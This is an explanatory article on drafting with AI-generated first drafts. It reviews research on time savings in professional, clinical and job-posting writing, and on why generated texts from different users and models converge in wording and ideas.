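# Writing from an AI-generated first draft: benefits, sameness and the skill of editing

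## What is a generated first draft, and how do writers use one?

A generated draft is a complete or near-complete text that a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces for a person to revise. The writer starts from it instead of from a blank page or their own rough version. It is usually compared with unassisted writing, which a person does without a model's help. Researchers call revising a machine-made text to make it fit for use "post-editing". The term comes from machine translation, where people have long corrected a computer's version to get better output faster (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026, *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*).

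Research on this way of working raises two recurring worries. The first is homogenisation: texts by different people may become more alike in wording, style, structure or ideas. This lowers collective diversity, which is how much texts by different writers differ from one another. It can happen even while each text gets better, and it is hard for any single writer to notice. The second worry is that people who must check generated drafts may lose the ability to do so, or never gain it, because the software now does the writing that would have trained them.

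### From notes to notice

A prompt is whatever a person types into a chatbot. The model behind the chatbot takes a string of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the string and runs the model again, so a 150-word notice takes roughly 200 rounds. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of training behind those probabilities. Pre-training fits the model to an enormous body of text until it predicts the next token well. Post-training then shifts the predictions towards good answers, for instance by fitting the model to sample requests paired with ideal responses, or by rewarding it according to scores from a second model that grades quality.

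Notes in the prompt are part of the text the model continues, and they make some continuations far more likely than others. Where the notes leave something out, the model usually fills the gap with what texts of that kind tend to contain.

Take an invented case. An office manager has to warn staff that the water will be off, and jots this down:

- water off Tues 9 March, 9 to 1, floors 3 to 6
- new valve in basement
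- ground floor toilets fine
- Dan flushes pipes after, green card on kitchen doors when done
- questions: Dan, ext. 214

The manager now needs an instruction to go with the notes. To generate the drafts in their experiment, Baumler and colleagues named the kind of text, asked for only the draft, without placeholders, set a length of about 150 words, and listed the participant's details as bullets. A similar request might return the following.

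> Dear colleagues,
>
> Please be aware that the water supply to floors 3 to 6 will be temporarily unavailable on Tuesday 9 March between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. while we install a new valve in the basement. We apologise for any inconvenience and appreciate your patience as we carry out this essential work.
>
> Toilets on the ground floor will remain available throughout. You may wish to fill kettles and water bottles before 9 a.m.
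>
> When the supply returns, the water may look cloudy for a short time. This is normal, and running the tap for a few minutes should clear it. Dan will also flush the pipes and will place a green card on each kitchen door once this is complete.
>
> If you have any questions or concerns, please do not hesitate to contact Dan on extension 214. Thank you for your understanding and cooperation.
>
> Kind regards,
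> The Facilities Team

The draft includes everything in the notes, plus two pieces of advice that the notes never mentioned. One, filling the kettles early, is sensible, and the manager had not thought of it. The other, running the tap, is common advice after a shut-off but wrong in this building, because the work shakes rust loose and Dan wants to flush it out in the basement before it reaches the kitchens. The manager knew this but had not written it down, so even a line-by-line check against the notes would not expose the mistake unless the manager remembered the rust.

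> Floors 3 to 6 will have no water on Tuesday 9 March from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. while we fit a new valve in the basement. The ground-floor toilets will work as usual. You may want to fill your kettle before nine. When the water comes back, please leave the taps off until you see a green card on your kitchen door. The work shakes rust loose, and Dan has to flush it out at the basement drain before it reaches the taps and coffee machines. Dan can answer questions on extension 214.

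The edited version is 86 words long. It cuts the apologies and thanks, moves the date to the top and keeps the mention of the kettles. Only the change about the taps affects what people do on the day.

### Which part of writing the model takes over

Research on AI and writing still relies on a theory that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. They divided writing into three activities, which Writing Commons' *Problem-Solving Strategies for Writers* summarises as planning (setting goals and working out a plan for the document), translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing (finding and correcting weaknesses in the text). Flower and Hayes also described a "monitor", the writer's running sense of how the text is going, which governs when the writer switches from one activity to another.

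Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, goes back to the original paper to stress that Flower and Hayes did not mean the three activities to follow a fixed order. Any of them can occur inside any other, and "planning happens mid-sentence". Had the manager written the notice unassisted, they would quite possibly have reached the sentence about the green card, asked why anyone should wait for a card, and thought of the rust. The generated draft supplied a smooth sentence there instead.

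A full draft thus replaces more than the wording. It settles what to include, in what order and with what emphasis, which is planning, and it leaves the writer with the reviewing. Students who wanted text from ChatGPT for an essay seldom kept the two apart: according to *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025), they typically did not ask for a plan and then, separately, for the words. The commonest request for wording alone, a sentence or paragraph built on an idea the student provided, came from just seven participants. (Some students do ask for an outline only, which hands over the planning and keeps the prose.)

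In a continuation, the writer starts a text and the model adds to it. *Making the Write Connections* (2025), a study of writing tools and what writers want from them, describes systems in which the person and the software take turns, and others in which the software fills in a missing part. The model puts ideas into words a piece at a time, so the writer can change direction between pieces.

In a rewrite, the writer starts with text they already have, judges it and asks the model to change it, sometimes over many rounds. One student quoted in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) had already rejected a verb and asked for a better one: "dont say improved, make it like worked or somethin better".

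When a writer asks for criticism, the model evaluates and the writer makes the changes, so the wording stays the writer's own. How much this helps must depend partly on what the writer asks. Most students in the essay study pasted in the assignment without specifying whether they wanted comments on content, organisation or clarity, and a couple asked only for a grade.

Writers differ in which stages of writing they want to control. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) interviewed 15 writers and found that those who care most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while those who care most about form, such as creative writers, wanted control over the wording and the reviewing. The writers in *Making the Write Connections* regarded putting ideas into words as the creative part and did not want AI involved in it, though many used AI when revising. A full AI draft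 conflicts with both preferences, so on this evidence it should appeal most when the writer has little stake in either the ideas or the phrasing, as with the notice about the water.

### Why people ask for the whole text

Routine messages are the simplest case. Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California, told the Associated Press how she uses a chatbot to write to parents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She scribbles a note without worrying about what she says, tells the chatbot what tone she wants, rereads the result and has the chatbot edit it again if it is not quite right. She reports fewer complaints from parents. Her messages have a known purpose and a familiar form, and she mostly wants the software to make them tactful.

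In *The Myth of the AI First Draft*, Leon Furze, a writer and former English teacher, acknowledges that a ready-made start attracts people who find beginning daunting, especially students who "don't know where to begin". He thinks they should resist it. He argues that people explore and connect what they know by writing, so a student who starts from a generated draft skips 90% of that work and may end up with something worth sharing without understanding it any better. The 90% figure is rhetorical, but the argument follows from Flower and Hayes. If writers do some of their planning while writing sentences, someone who did not write the sentences missed some of the planning. Furze suggests talking instead. He dictated the essay on a long run, then had software transcribe it and chatbots tidy the transcript, which kept the ideas and their order his own.

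One reader replied under the essay that writing is only one way to form ideas, and that such tools could help people with dyslexia, or without much time, make themselves heard. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023) is an early account by researchers of their own use of the software. One of them, under the name Sam, had GPT-4 rewrite messages to sound confident and concise. Grammarly scored the new versions as clearer and more engaging, but trusted peers often preferred the originals and called the rewrites "robotic". Sam kept using the rewrites because Sam felt more confident working with the model than writing alone. Sam also had ChatGPT translate a holiday greeting for relatives abroad into their language, which Sam understood fairly well but could not write well. For someone in that position, checking a draft is much easier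 than producing one. This is one person's experience with a 2023 model, and its most useful finding is that Sam and the peers judged the rewrites differently.

Office software has made generating a first draft close to a default. Furze traces the idea to a well-meant response to cheating, when people who worried that students would generate whole essays looked for a more acceptable use of AI. Microsoft then built drafting into Copilot, its AI assistant, and promoted first drafts as an aid for blind and dyslexic users. Furze found that opening a new document in Copilot for Word brought up the drafting chatbot automatically.

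### How common each use is

The best evidence on what people ask for comes from a study by Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million consumer conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model then sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Writing was the most common use at work, making up about 40% of work-related messages. In about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they supplied, and in the rest they asked for something new.

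The two-thirds figure combines three categories: editing or critiquing, translation, and "argument or summary generation". David Deming, one of the paper's authors, reports in his newsletter, forklightning, that writing made up 28.1% of all messages, editing or critiquing supplied text 10.6%, and translation 4.5%. Editing and critiquing therefore make up about 38% of writing requests. Even that may overstate how often people polish their own prose, since the supplied text could be a colleague's email, and a request to shorten a draft the model wrote earlier could plausibly fall in the same category. Hatzidakis's scribbled notes might count as either editing or new writing. The finding holds as worded, but it does not show that most people write first and ask for help afterwards. By the same arithmetic, requests for new text, which include fiction as well as emails and letters, were roughly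 9% of all messages.

Writing's share of ChatGPT use has since fallen, from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, but total messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of writing requests more than tripled. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that writing was still among the three leading uses in August 2026 and that more than one billion people use ChatGPT. It also reports that people were more than twice as likely to want a finished output or a completed task at work as elsewhere. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual material was the leading work use on consumer plans, though its share declined as more specialised tasks gained. None of these figures include business accounts or drafts requested inside Word.

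*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup polling from the second quarter of 2026, when 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs. Writing and editing was the most common purpose, named by 51% of those users, or a little over a quarter of all workers. The question did not separate drafting from editing. Regular use is less common. In August 2026, Gallup found that 16% of employees used AI daily and 32% used it at least a few times a week.

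Students seem to hand over less of their writing to AI than the public argument about cheating suggests. Bodei, Brumby and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Writing with AI*, surveyed 107 students at British universities and interviewed 12 postgraduates. AI use was widespread, but most students confined it to a few stages. Some used it early, for ideas, sources and plans, and others used it late, for drafting and reviewing. A third group used it to link the early and late stages and keep the work moving. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and that students tend to under-report AI use. Logs of real conversations avoid the under-reporting. In the student logs behind *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), requests to reword, polish or translate the student's own text were the smallest of five categories, though they were more concentrated in courses with a lot of writing. This is compatible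 with the figures for ChatGPT as a whole, where editing is also a modest share of all messages but a large share of those about writing.

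## Does a generated draft save time or improve the result?

In the best-known early experiment, people who could use ChatGPT wrote faster and got better grades. Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science* in July 2023, describes the experiment. Earlier that year, the two MIT economists recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, and asked each to complete two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were told they could use it on the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing how the writers had produced them. The writers earned more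 money for higher grades.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The group with access to ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and its grades were 18% higher. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger, because a fifth of those with access didn't use it and some of the control group did.

Weaker writers gained most from using ChatGPT. People with a low grade on the first task typically rose by one or two points on the second, while people with a high grade kept it and finished about ten minutes sooner. Grades on the first task also predicted grades on the second less well with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 in the control group.

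Very little of this came from editing, because GPT-3.5 wrote this kind of text better than many of the participants. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output unchanged. About half said they had edited it, but after pasting in a large block of text they stayed active for only 3.3 minutes on average, often just to fill in a placeholder or move a sentence. Those who spent longer did not get better grades, and the graders rated unedited ChatGPT output as highly as the versions people had worked on.

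It could do so because the tasks required no precise facts and no knowledge of a particular firm or customer, and a short prompt could describe each one completely. Noy and Zhang chose such tasks deliberately, since they could not afford to have graders fact-check hundreds of open-ended texts. The grades therefore measure how well a text reads to a competent stranger. Such a reader would probably also have given the generated notice about the water shut-off a good grade, despite its wrong advice about the taps.

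Two weeks after Noy and Zhang's experiment, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked the specific knowledge their writing depended on. Noy and Zhang expected smaller savings in real jobs than in their experiment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a later study of 11 occupations, found average savings of 2.8% of working time, according to the trade article *HireAI Platform Uses Generative AI For Staffing Challenges*. This is compatible with the larger savings in the experiment, because someone who saves 40% of the time on writing that fills 7% of the week saves 2.8% of the week.

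### A creative task

*Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in Venice. In it, 360 people, mostly students, wrote about 150 words on what they would create if they could make things simply by thinking. For 212 of them, the screen included a ChatGPT window they could use as they liked. Four outside readers, who did not know about the ChatGPT window, scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

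Texts written without AI averaged about 5.7, and access to ChatGPT raised the average by 0.3 of a point. The whole gain came from people who used it. Nearly a quarter of those with access never sent a message, and they scored no better than the group without AI.

Scores also varied with the number of messages participants sent. On the curve that Atzori and colleagues fitted, someone who sent one message scored about 0.1 of a point higher than the group without AI, and someone who sent three scored about 0.5 higher. The gain peaked at about 0.9 with eight messages, then fell. Getting a full draft takes one message, so on this curve a writer who stops there gains almost nothing. However, although the study assigned ChatGPT at random, participants chose how many messages to send, and keener writers may have sent more. Participants sent about three messages on average, so the peak at eight also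 rests on relatively few people.

Atzori and colleagues also compared each finished text with everything ChatGPT had written for its author. Asking for ideas was associated with higher scores only because people who did so then used more of ChatGPT's language in their own text. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT helped mainly with developing and phrasing ideas. As in Noy and Zhang's experiment, differences between writers mattered less when AI was available. Without it, longer texts scored higher, and so, up to a point, did texts by people who did well on a test that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. With ChatGPT, neither text length nor test performance predicted the score.

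The Venice paper gives no figures on speed. An MIT experiment on story writing found only a small time saving.

### Doctors' replies to patients

Patients now send their doctors many questions through hospital websites, and each reply has to be accurate about that patient. In April 2023 Epic Systems, whose software holds patients' records, announced a pilot in which a language model drafts the reply. Many American health systems have since adopted the feature, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement by the American Society of Nephrology. The doctor sees the draft beside the patient's message and chooses whether to start from it or from a blank reply. The software logs every click, so researchers can time the reading and the writing separately.

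Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used these logs at UC San Diego Health in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*. Fifty-two doctors volunteered and were randomly assigned to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later. They were also compared with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and made the replies 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but that change could be due to chance. The doctors had typically spent about 26 seconds reading and 70 writing, so they read for about six seconds longer and wrote for perhaps four seconds less.

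One published example shows how a draft can add reading time. A patient wrote that their knee was better but their elbow was not. The 103-word draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, about the knee, and wrote the rest of the 59-word reply from scratch, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that the patient should come in for an examination first. Besides the patient's message, the doctor had to read a draft that was longer than the final reply.

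*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing when it followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. They started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages. That figure overstates how useful the drafts were, because in more than half of those replies they kept hardly any of the draft's wording. They made real use of the draft in 227 replies, about a quarter of the total.

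| Typical (median) reply | Blank start | Started from draft, kept under 10% | Started from draft, kept 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Writing | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |
| Length sent | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

(The rows do not add up exactly, because each figure is a separate median.)

When clinicians kept much of the draft, they spent 14 fewer seconds writing and 19 more seconds reading. The total times, 153 and 157 seconds, are too close to tell apart. The comparison probably favors the drafts, because clinicians chose when to use one and presumably did so when it was already close to what they wanted. But they also sent longer replies in about the same time. Whether that is a gain depends on whether patients want longer replies, which Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not examine.

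New York University's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a small time saving. Clinicians took a median of 331 seconds when they used a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch. But they used only 19.4% of the drafts they saw. At that rate, spending six seconds on each rejected draft would cancel the time saved on the others.

Doctors often like the drafts even when they save no time. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a trial of the feature by Garcia and colleagues with 162 clinicians. Reading and writing times did not change, but the clinicians who answered a survey reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found a similar pattern across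 35 studies of drafted replies. Use was low, clinicians edited almost every draft, messages were longer and time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened. Correcting a reply may be less tiring than starting one, even if it takes as long. That could help a doctor answering messages in the evening, but the evidence comes from clinicians' own reports, often after they volunteered to try the software.

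### An estimate of editing, not a measurement

In July 2026, coverage of a Dartmouth paper was contradictory. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reported that drafts often create more editing work than they save. JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal, reported that the best models cut expected editing by 25% to 26%.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates editing by comparing model-drafted replies to patients' messages with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. Seegmiller and colleagues trained another model to check each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Content missing from the draft counted as an expected addition, and content found only in the draft counted as an expected deletion. The study did not time anyone editing a draft.

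Two shares follow from this count. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The paper combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and treats the result as the expected cut in editing. Suppose a draft has eight sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two of those four appear in the draft. Precision is 2/8, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.33, so the paper would expect the draft to save a third of the editing.

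The best result, 0.26, came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that explained the themes a good reply covers. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wanted to say, and only 20% of each draft was worth keeping. Gemini was tested on 100 partly synthetic messages because Seegmiller and colleagues did not give real ones to commercial models, to protect privacy. On 300 real messages, three smaller models that they could run themselves averaged 0.14 at best.

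This crude measure can overstate the work of using a draft. It counts deletions and additions equally, although deleting a sentence takes much less time than writing one. It also assumes that the doctor would accept only one particular reply, when they might happily send a draft that makes the same point differently. But the measure can also understate the work, because it leaves out the time spent reading the draft and checking whether it is true.

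When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another clinician, it scored 0.24, slightly below Gemini, because doctors differ so much in what they choose to say. Models have improved considerably since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those differences will still limit a better model that knows nothing about the individual doctor.

The idea that editing may take longer than writing comes from Dartmouth's own announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the paper, suggests there that a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may be better off starting afresh, and guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors change less than 30%. He also reports that doctors he works with estimate that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The announcement leaves measuring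 doctors' time to future work.

### When a draft pays

Underneath all these results is a simple sum. A draft saves time when

reading the draft + checking it + editing it < writing afresh

The doctor has to read the patient's message either way, so that time doesn't affect the comparison. A doctor writing from scratch also has to look up whatever their own reply needs, while a doctor starting from a draft has to check every claim in it, including points they would never have raised.

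Two messages can serve as examples, with invented but realistic times. In the routine one, a patient asks whether a repeat prescription is ready and whether to take the tablets with food. The difficult one is a real case from the Dartmouth announcement, in which a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft attributed the nausea to the drug and mentioned changes to her diet. The doctor deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant.

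| Minutes | Reading | Checking | Editing | Total with draft | Writing afresh | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat prescription | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant nausea | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | −1.3 |

The nausea draft takes extra time because the doctor has to consider its explanation before rejecting it, and then write the question it left out. Seegmiller and colleagues found this to be a general pattern. With minimal instructions, the smaller models put a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, while clinicians put one in 34% of their replies. These models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

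Suppose a doctor gets 20 messages in a day, 14 like the prescription and 6 like the nausea. The drafts save 7 minutes on the routine messages and add 7.8 on the difficult ones. On average they seem to make no difference, much as in the hospital logs, although they helped with 14 of the 20 messages. A doctor who recognises the difficult messages and abandons each draft after half a minute loses only 3 minutes on those six and ends the day 4 minutes ahead. Much of the saving therefore depends on abandoning unsuitable drafts early. The Dutch clinicians who started from a draft and then replaced nearly all of it were the slowest group in the table, at 171 seconds.

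Whether a draft saves time also depends on the writer. Someone like Sam, who could read the relatives' language but not write it well, takes so long to write from scratch that a draft saves time even when it needs a fair amount of correction.

A generated draft looks most worthwhile when the writer skips checking it. Skipping the check was harmless in Noy and Zhang's experiment, because there were almost no facts to check. It is dangerous in a reply to a patient, and doctors have missed errors that researchers planted in drafts. In other kinds of writing, an unchecked draft does no obvious harm to the sender but burdens whoever has to read it.

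### When the reader pays for the time saved

Job advertisements are the clearest case. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment run in mid-2023 on a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work. A random half of the employers about to post their first job could describe it in a sentence or two and have a model write the full post. These employers were 19% more likely to publish a post and spent 44% less time writing it, but they made no more hires than the others.

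According to *More, but Worse* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, three-quarters of the employers accepted the offer of a draft. The page urged them to review it and make it their own, but they changed very little. Their published posts scored 0.89 for similarity to the drafts, where 1 means identical. Employers who were offered a draft, including those who declined it, spent about 4.5 minutes writing on average, against 8 for the control group.

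The drafts made posts worse by filling in what the employer had not decided. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* contrasts a request for a programmer who knows Python and Julia and has at least four years' experience with the generated version, which describes an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering. An employer with a finished draft can publish it without working out which languages matter, as writing the post unaided would require. The employer then receives applications from people who know the wrong ones.

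Drafts also brought in less serious employers. Writing a job post used to take some effort, which put off people who only wanted to see who was available, and a long, detailed post usually meant that the employer had spent time on it. With the drafts, posts were roughly the same length however much effort the employer had made, so jobseekers could no longer use length to judge how serious an employer was.

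The counts in *More, but Worse* make it hard to tell how much of the damage came from vague wording. Out of every 1,000 employers in the control group, about 248 published a post and 48 made a hire. Out of every 1,000 who were offered drafts, about 304 published and 48 hired. Hires per post fell from 19.2% to 15.7%. This could have happened because the 56 extra posts led to no hires and the drafts did no harm to the rest, or because some of the extra posts led to hires while vague wording kept other employers from hiring. Wiles and Horton measured the vagueness directly, but its effect on hiring is an inference.

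Job posts from the group with AI-generated drafts attracted 106,565 more applications than posts from the control group, but no more people got work. Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' losses per post were six times as large as the time employers saved. Publishing a draft unread made sense for each employer, which is why Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee, ten cents or a dollar, to discourage posts from people with no real interest in hiring.

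Being offered a draft can leave people worse off if they keep a bad one. In an essay on the experiment, Wiles and Horton (2024) point out that people often do. Some research suggests that people accept suggestions even when they would have produced something better alone.

Applicants can pass work to employers in the same way. In experiments on hiring and start-up investment, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports that when applicants and founders could use ChatGPT, the people judging them became 4% to 9% less accurate at picking the good ones, though accuracy improved in some settings. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes research by Galdin and Silbert on a website for freelance coders, where a proposal tailored to the job used to show that the applicant had read the post and made an effort. Once anyone could generate such a proposal, employers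 needed another way to tell.

Help with writing does not always shift the burden like this. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Those who got software help with the writing in their résumés were 8% more likely to find work. A résumé consists of facts that only the applicant can supply, so the software could make them easier to read but could do little to replace them with generic text.

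## Why do generated drafts resemble one another?

The generated job posts were roughly the same length, and other kinds of generated drafts also resemble one another in wording, structure and ideas. This is partly because of how the software picks words, and partly because many people send similar requests to the same few models.

### How two people get the same opening

A sampling rule picks each new token at random from the model's list of possibilities, favoring likelier ones. Two people who type the same request therefore seldom get the same text, but both texts come from the same list with the same odds.

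As a toy example, suppose there are only three ways to open the notice about the water, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two colleagues each ask for a draft. The chance that both get the first opening is 0.5 × 0.5, and the chance that they share any opening is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the power is 2, so each probability is squared.

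| Opening | Probability at temperature 1 | Squared | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please be aware that…" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.38 = 0.658 |
| "We would like to inform you…" | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.38 = 0.237 |
| "Floors 3 to 6 will have no water…" | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.38 = 0.105 |
| Total | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |

The chance that the two colleagues share an opening is now

0.658² + 0.237² + 0.105² = 0.433 + 0.056 + 0.011 = 0.50

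If 20 people in an office asked for the same notice, about 13 of them would get "Please be aware", instead of 10.

A whole draft involves many such choices. If two drafts each involved ten, with a 0.38 chance of matching on each, they would agree on about four on average, but only about one pair in 16,000 would agree on all ten. Real choices aren't independent, because each token changes the odds for the next, but the calculation shows how drafts can share openings, phrases and points without being identical.

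Raising the temperature makes drafts less alike, but it also makes nonsense more likely. At a temperature of 2, the three openings become almost equally likely and the chance of a match falls to 0.35. A real model, however, also gives a tiny probability to thousands of words that make no sense there. If the example included 1,000 of them, each with a probability of one in a million, they would open about one draft in a thousand at a temperature of 1 and 37% of drafts at 2. This is because a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability, which enlarges tiny numbers far more than large ones.

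Real models have much the same problem. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested 14 of them and found that a few tokens have most of the probability, followed by a long tail that mixes sensible tokens with senseless ones. Cutting off the tail removes the nonsense but also sensible alternatives, and these losses multiply as the text gets longer. Their examples of narrow output include GPT-5.5 repeatedly answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, and a dataset of stories generated by GPT-4 in which 59% begin "Once upon a time".

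### How training narrows the choice

Post-training changes these odds before any user types a request. It usually consists of instruction tuning on sample requests and replies, followed by preference training, which rewards the kinds of reply that people rated highly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the ratings themselves favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings. Within each pair, both replies answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters still tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, where "typical" means more probable according to a model that has had only pre-training. Zhang and colleagues express this as

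reward = true quality + α × log(probability before post-training)

Here α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If they didn't care about it, α would be 0. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which pre-trained model supplied the probabilities.

Preference training looks for the highest reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Among replies of equal quality, the best solution is to raise each original probability to the power

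γ = 1 + α/β

and rescale. This is the same calculation as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and the chance that the two colleagues share an opening rises from 0.38 to 0.50 although nobody has touched the temperature. The effect is strongest when many replies are equally good, as with jokes, stories and polite notices, because then typicality is all that separates them.

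The formula describes ideal training, and much of the narrowing seems to happen earlier. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared versions of four open models saved after each stage of post-training. Each version answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. The researchers scored how similar the answers were in meaning, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Texts that mean the same score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. After instruction tuning alone, the answers to most prompts already averaged above 0.7, and the later stages raised the scores only modestly.

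Fortier and colleagues then tested models that had had no post-training. When they gave Llama 3.1 the words "Here is a metaphor about time" to complete, it produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. So the preference for the river existed before post-training, and an opening that sounded like a helpful assistant was enough to trigger it.

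### How similar different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of this similarity. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each. The main analysis covers 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a short description of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

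In the study by Jiang and colleagues, most metaphors for time compared it to a river, and a smaller group drew on weaving. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by many rarer images such as a glacier or a candle. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it makes models look more alike than most of the other topics do.

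Their more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with those of answers to unrelated prompts, which score 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. All same-prompt pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but less than the first figures suggested. A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and without human answers nobody could tell whether models repeat it more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site, but suspected that most of the submissions were AI-generated.

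Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using answers that volunteers had written for an earlier project. They compared these with answers from 23 downloadable models to 390 prompts in 13 languages. In every language except Basque, answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people. The human answers were much shorter, about 585 characters against 2,337, but cutting every text to 500 characters hardly changed how much more alike one model's repeated answers were than the human ones. The study had only about three human answers per prompt and left out the leading commercial models.

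The figures below all come from the same similarity software, though the prompts and models differ between studies.

| Texts compared | Typical similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answers to unrelated prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same prompt | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Generated answers, same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
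| Two different models, same prompt | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model twice, same prompt | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

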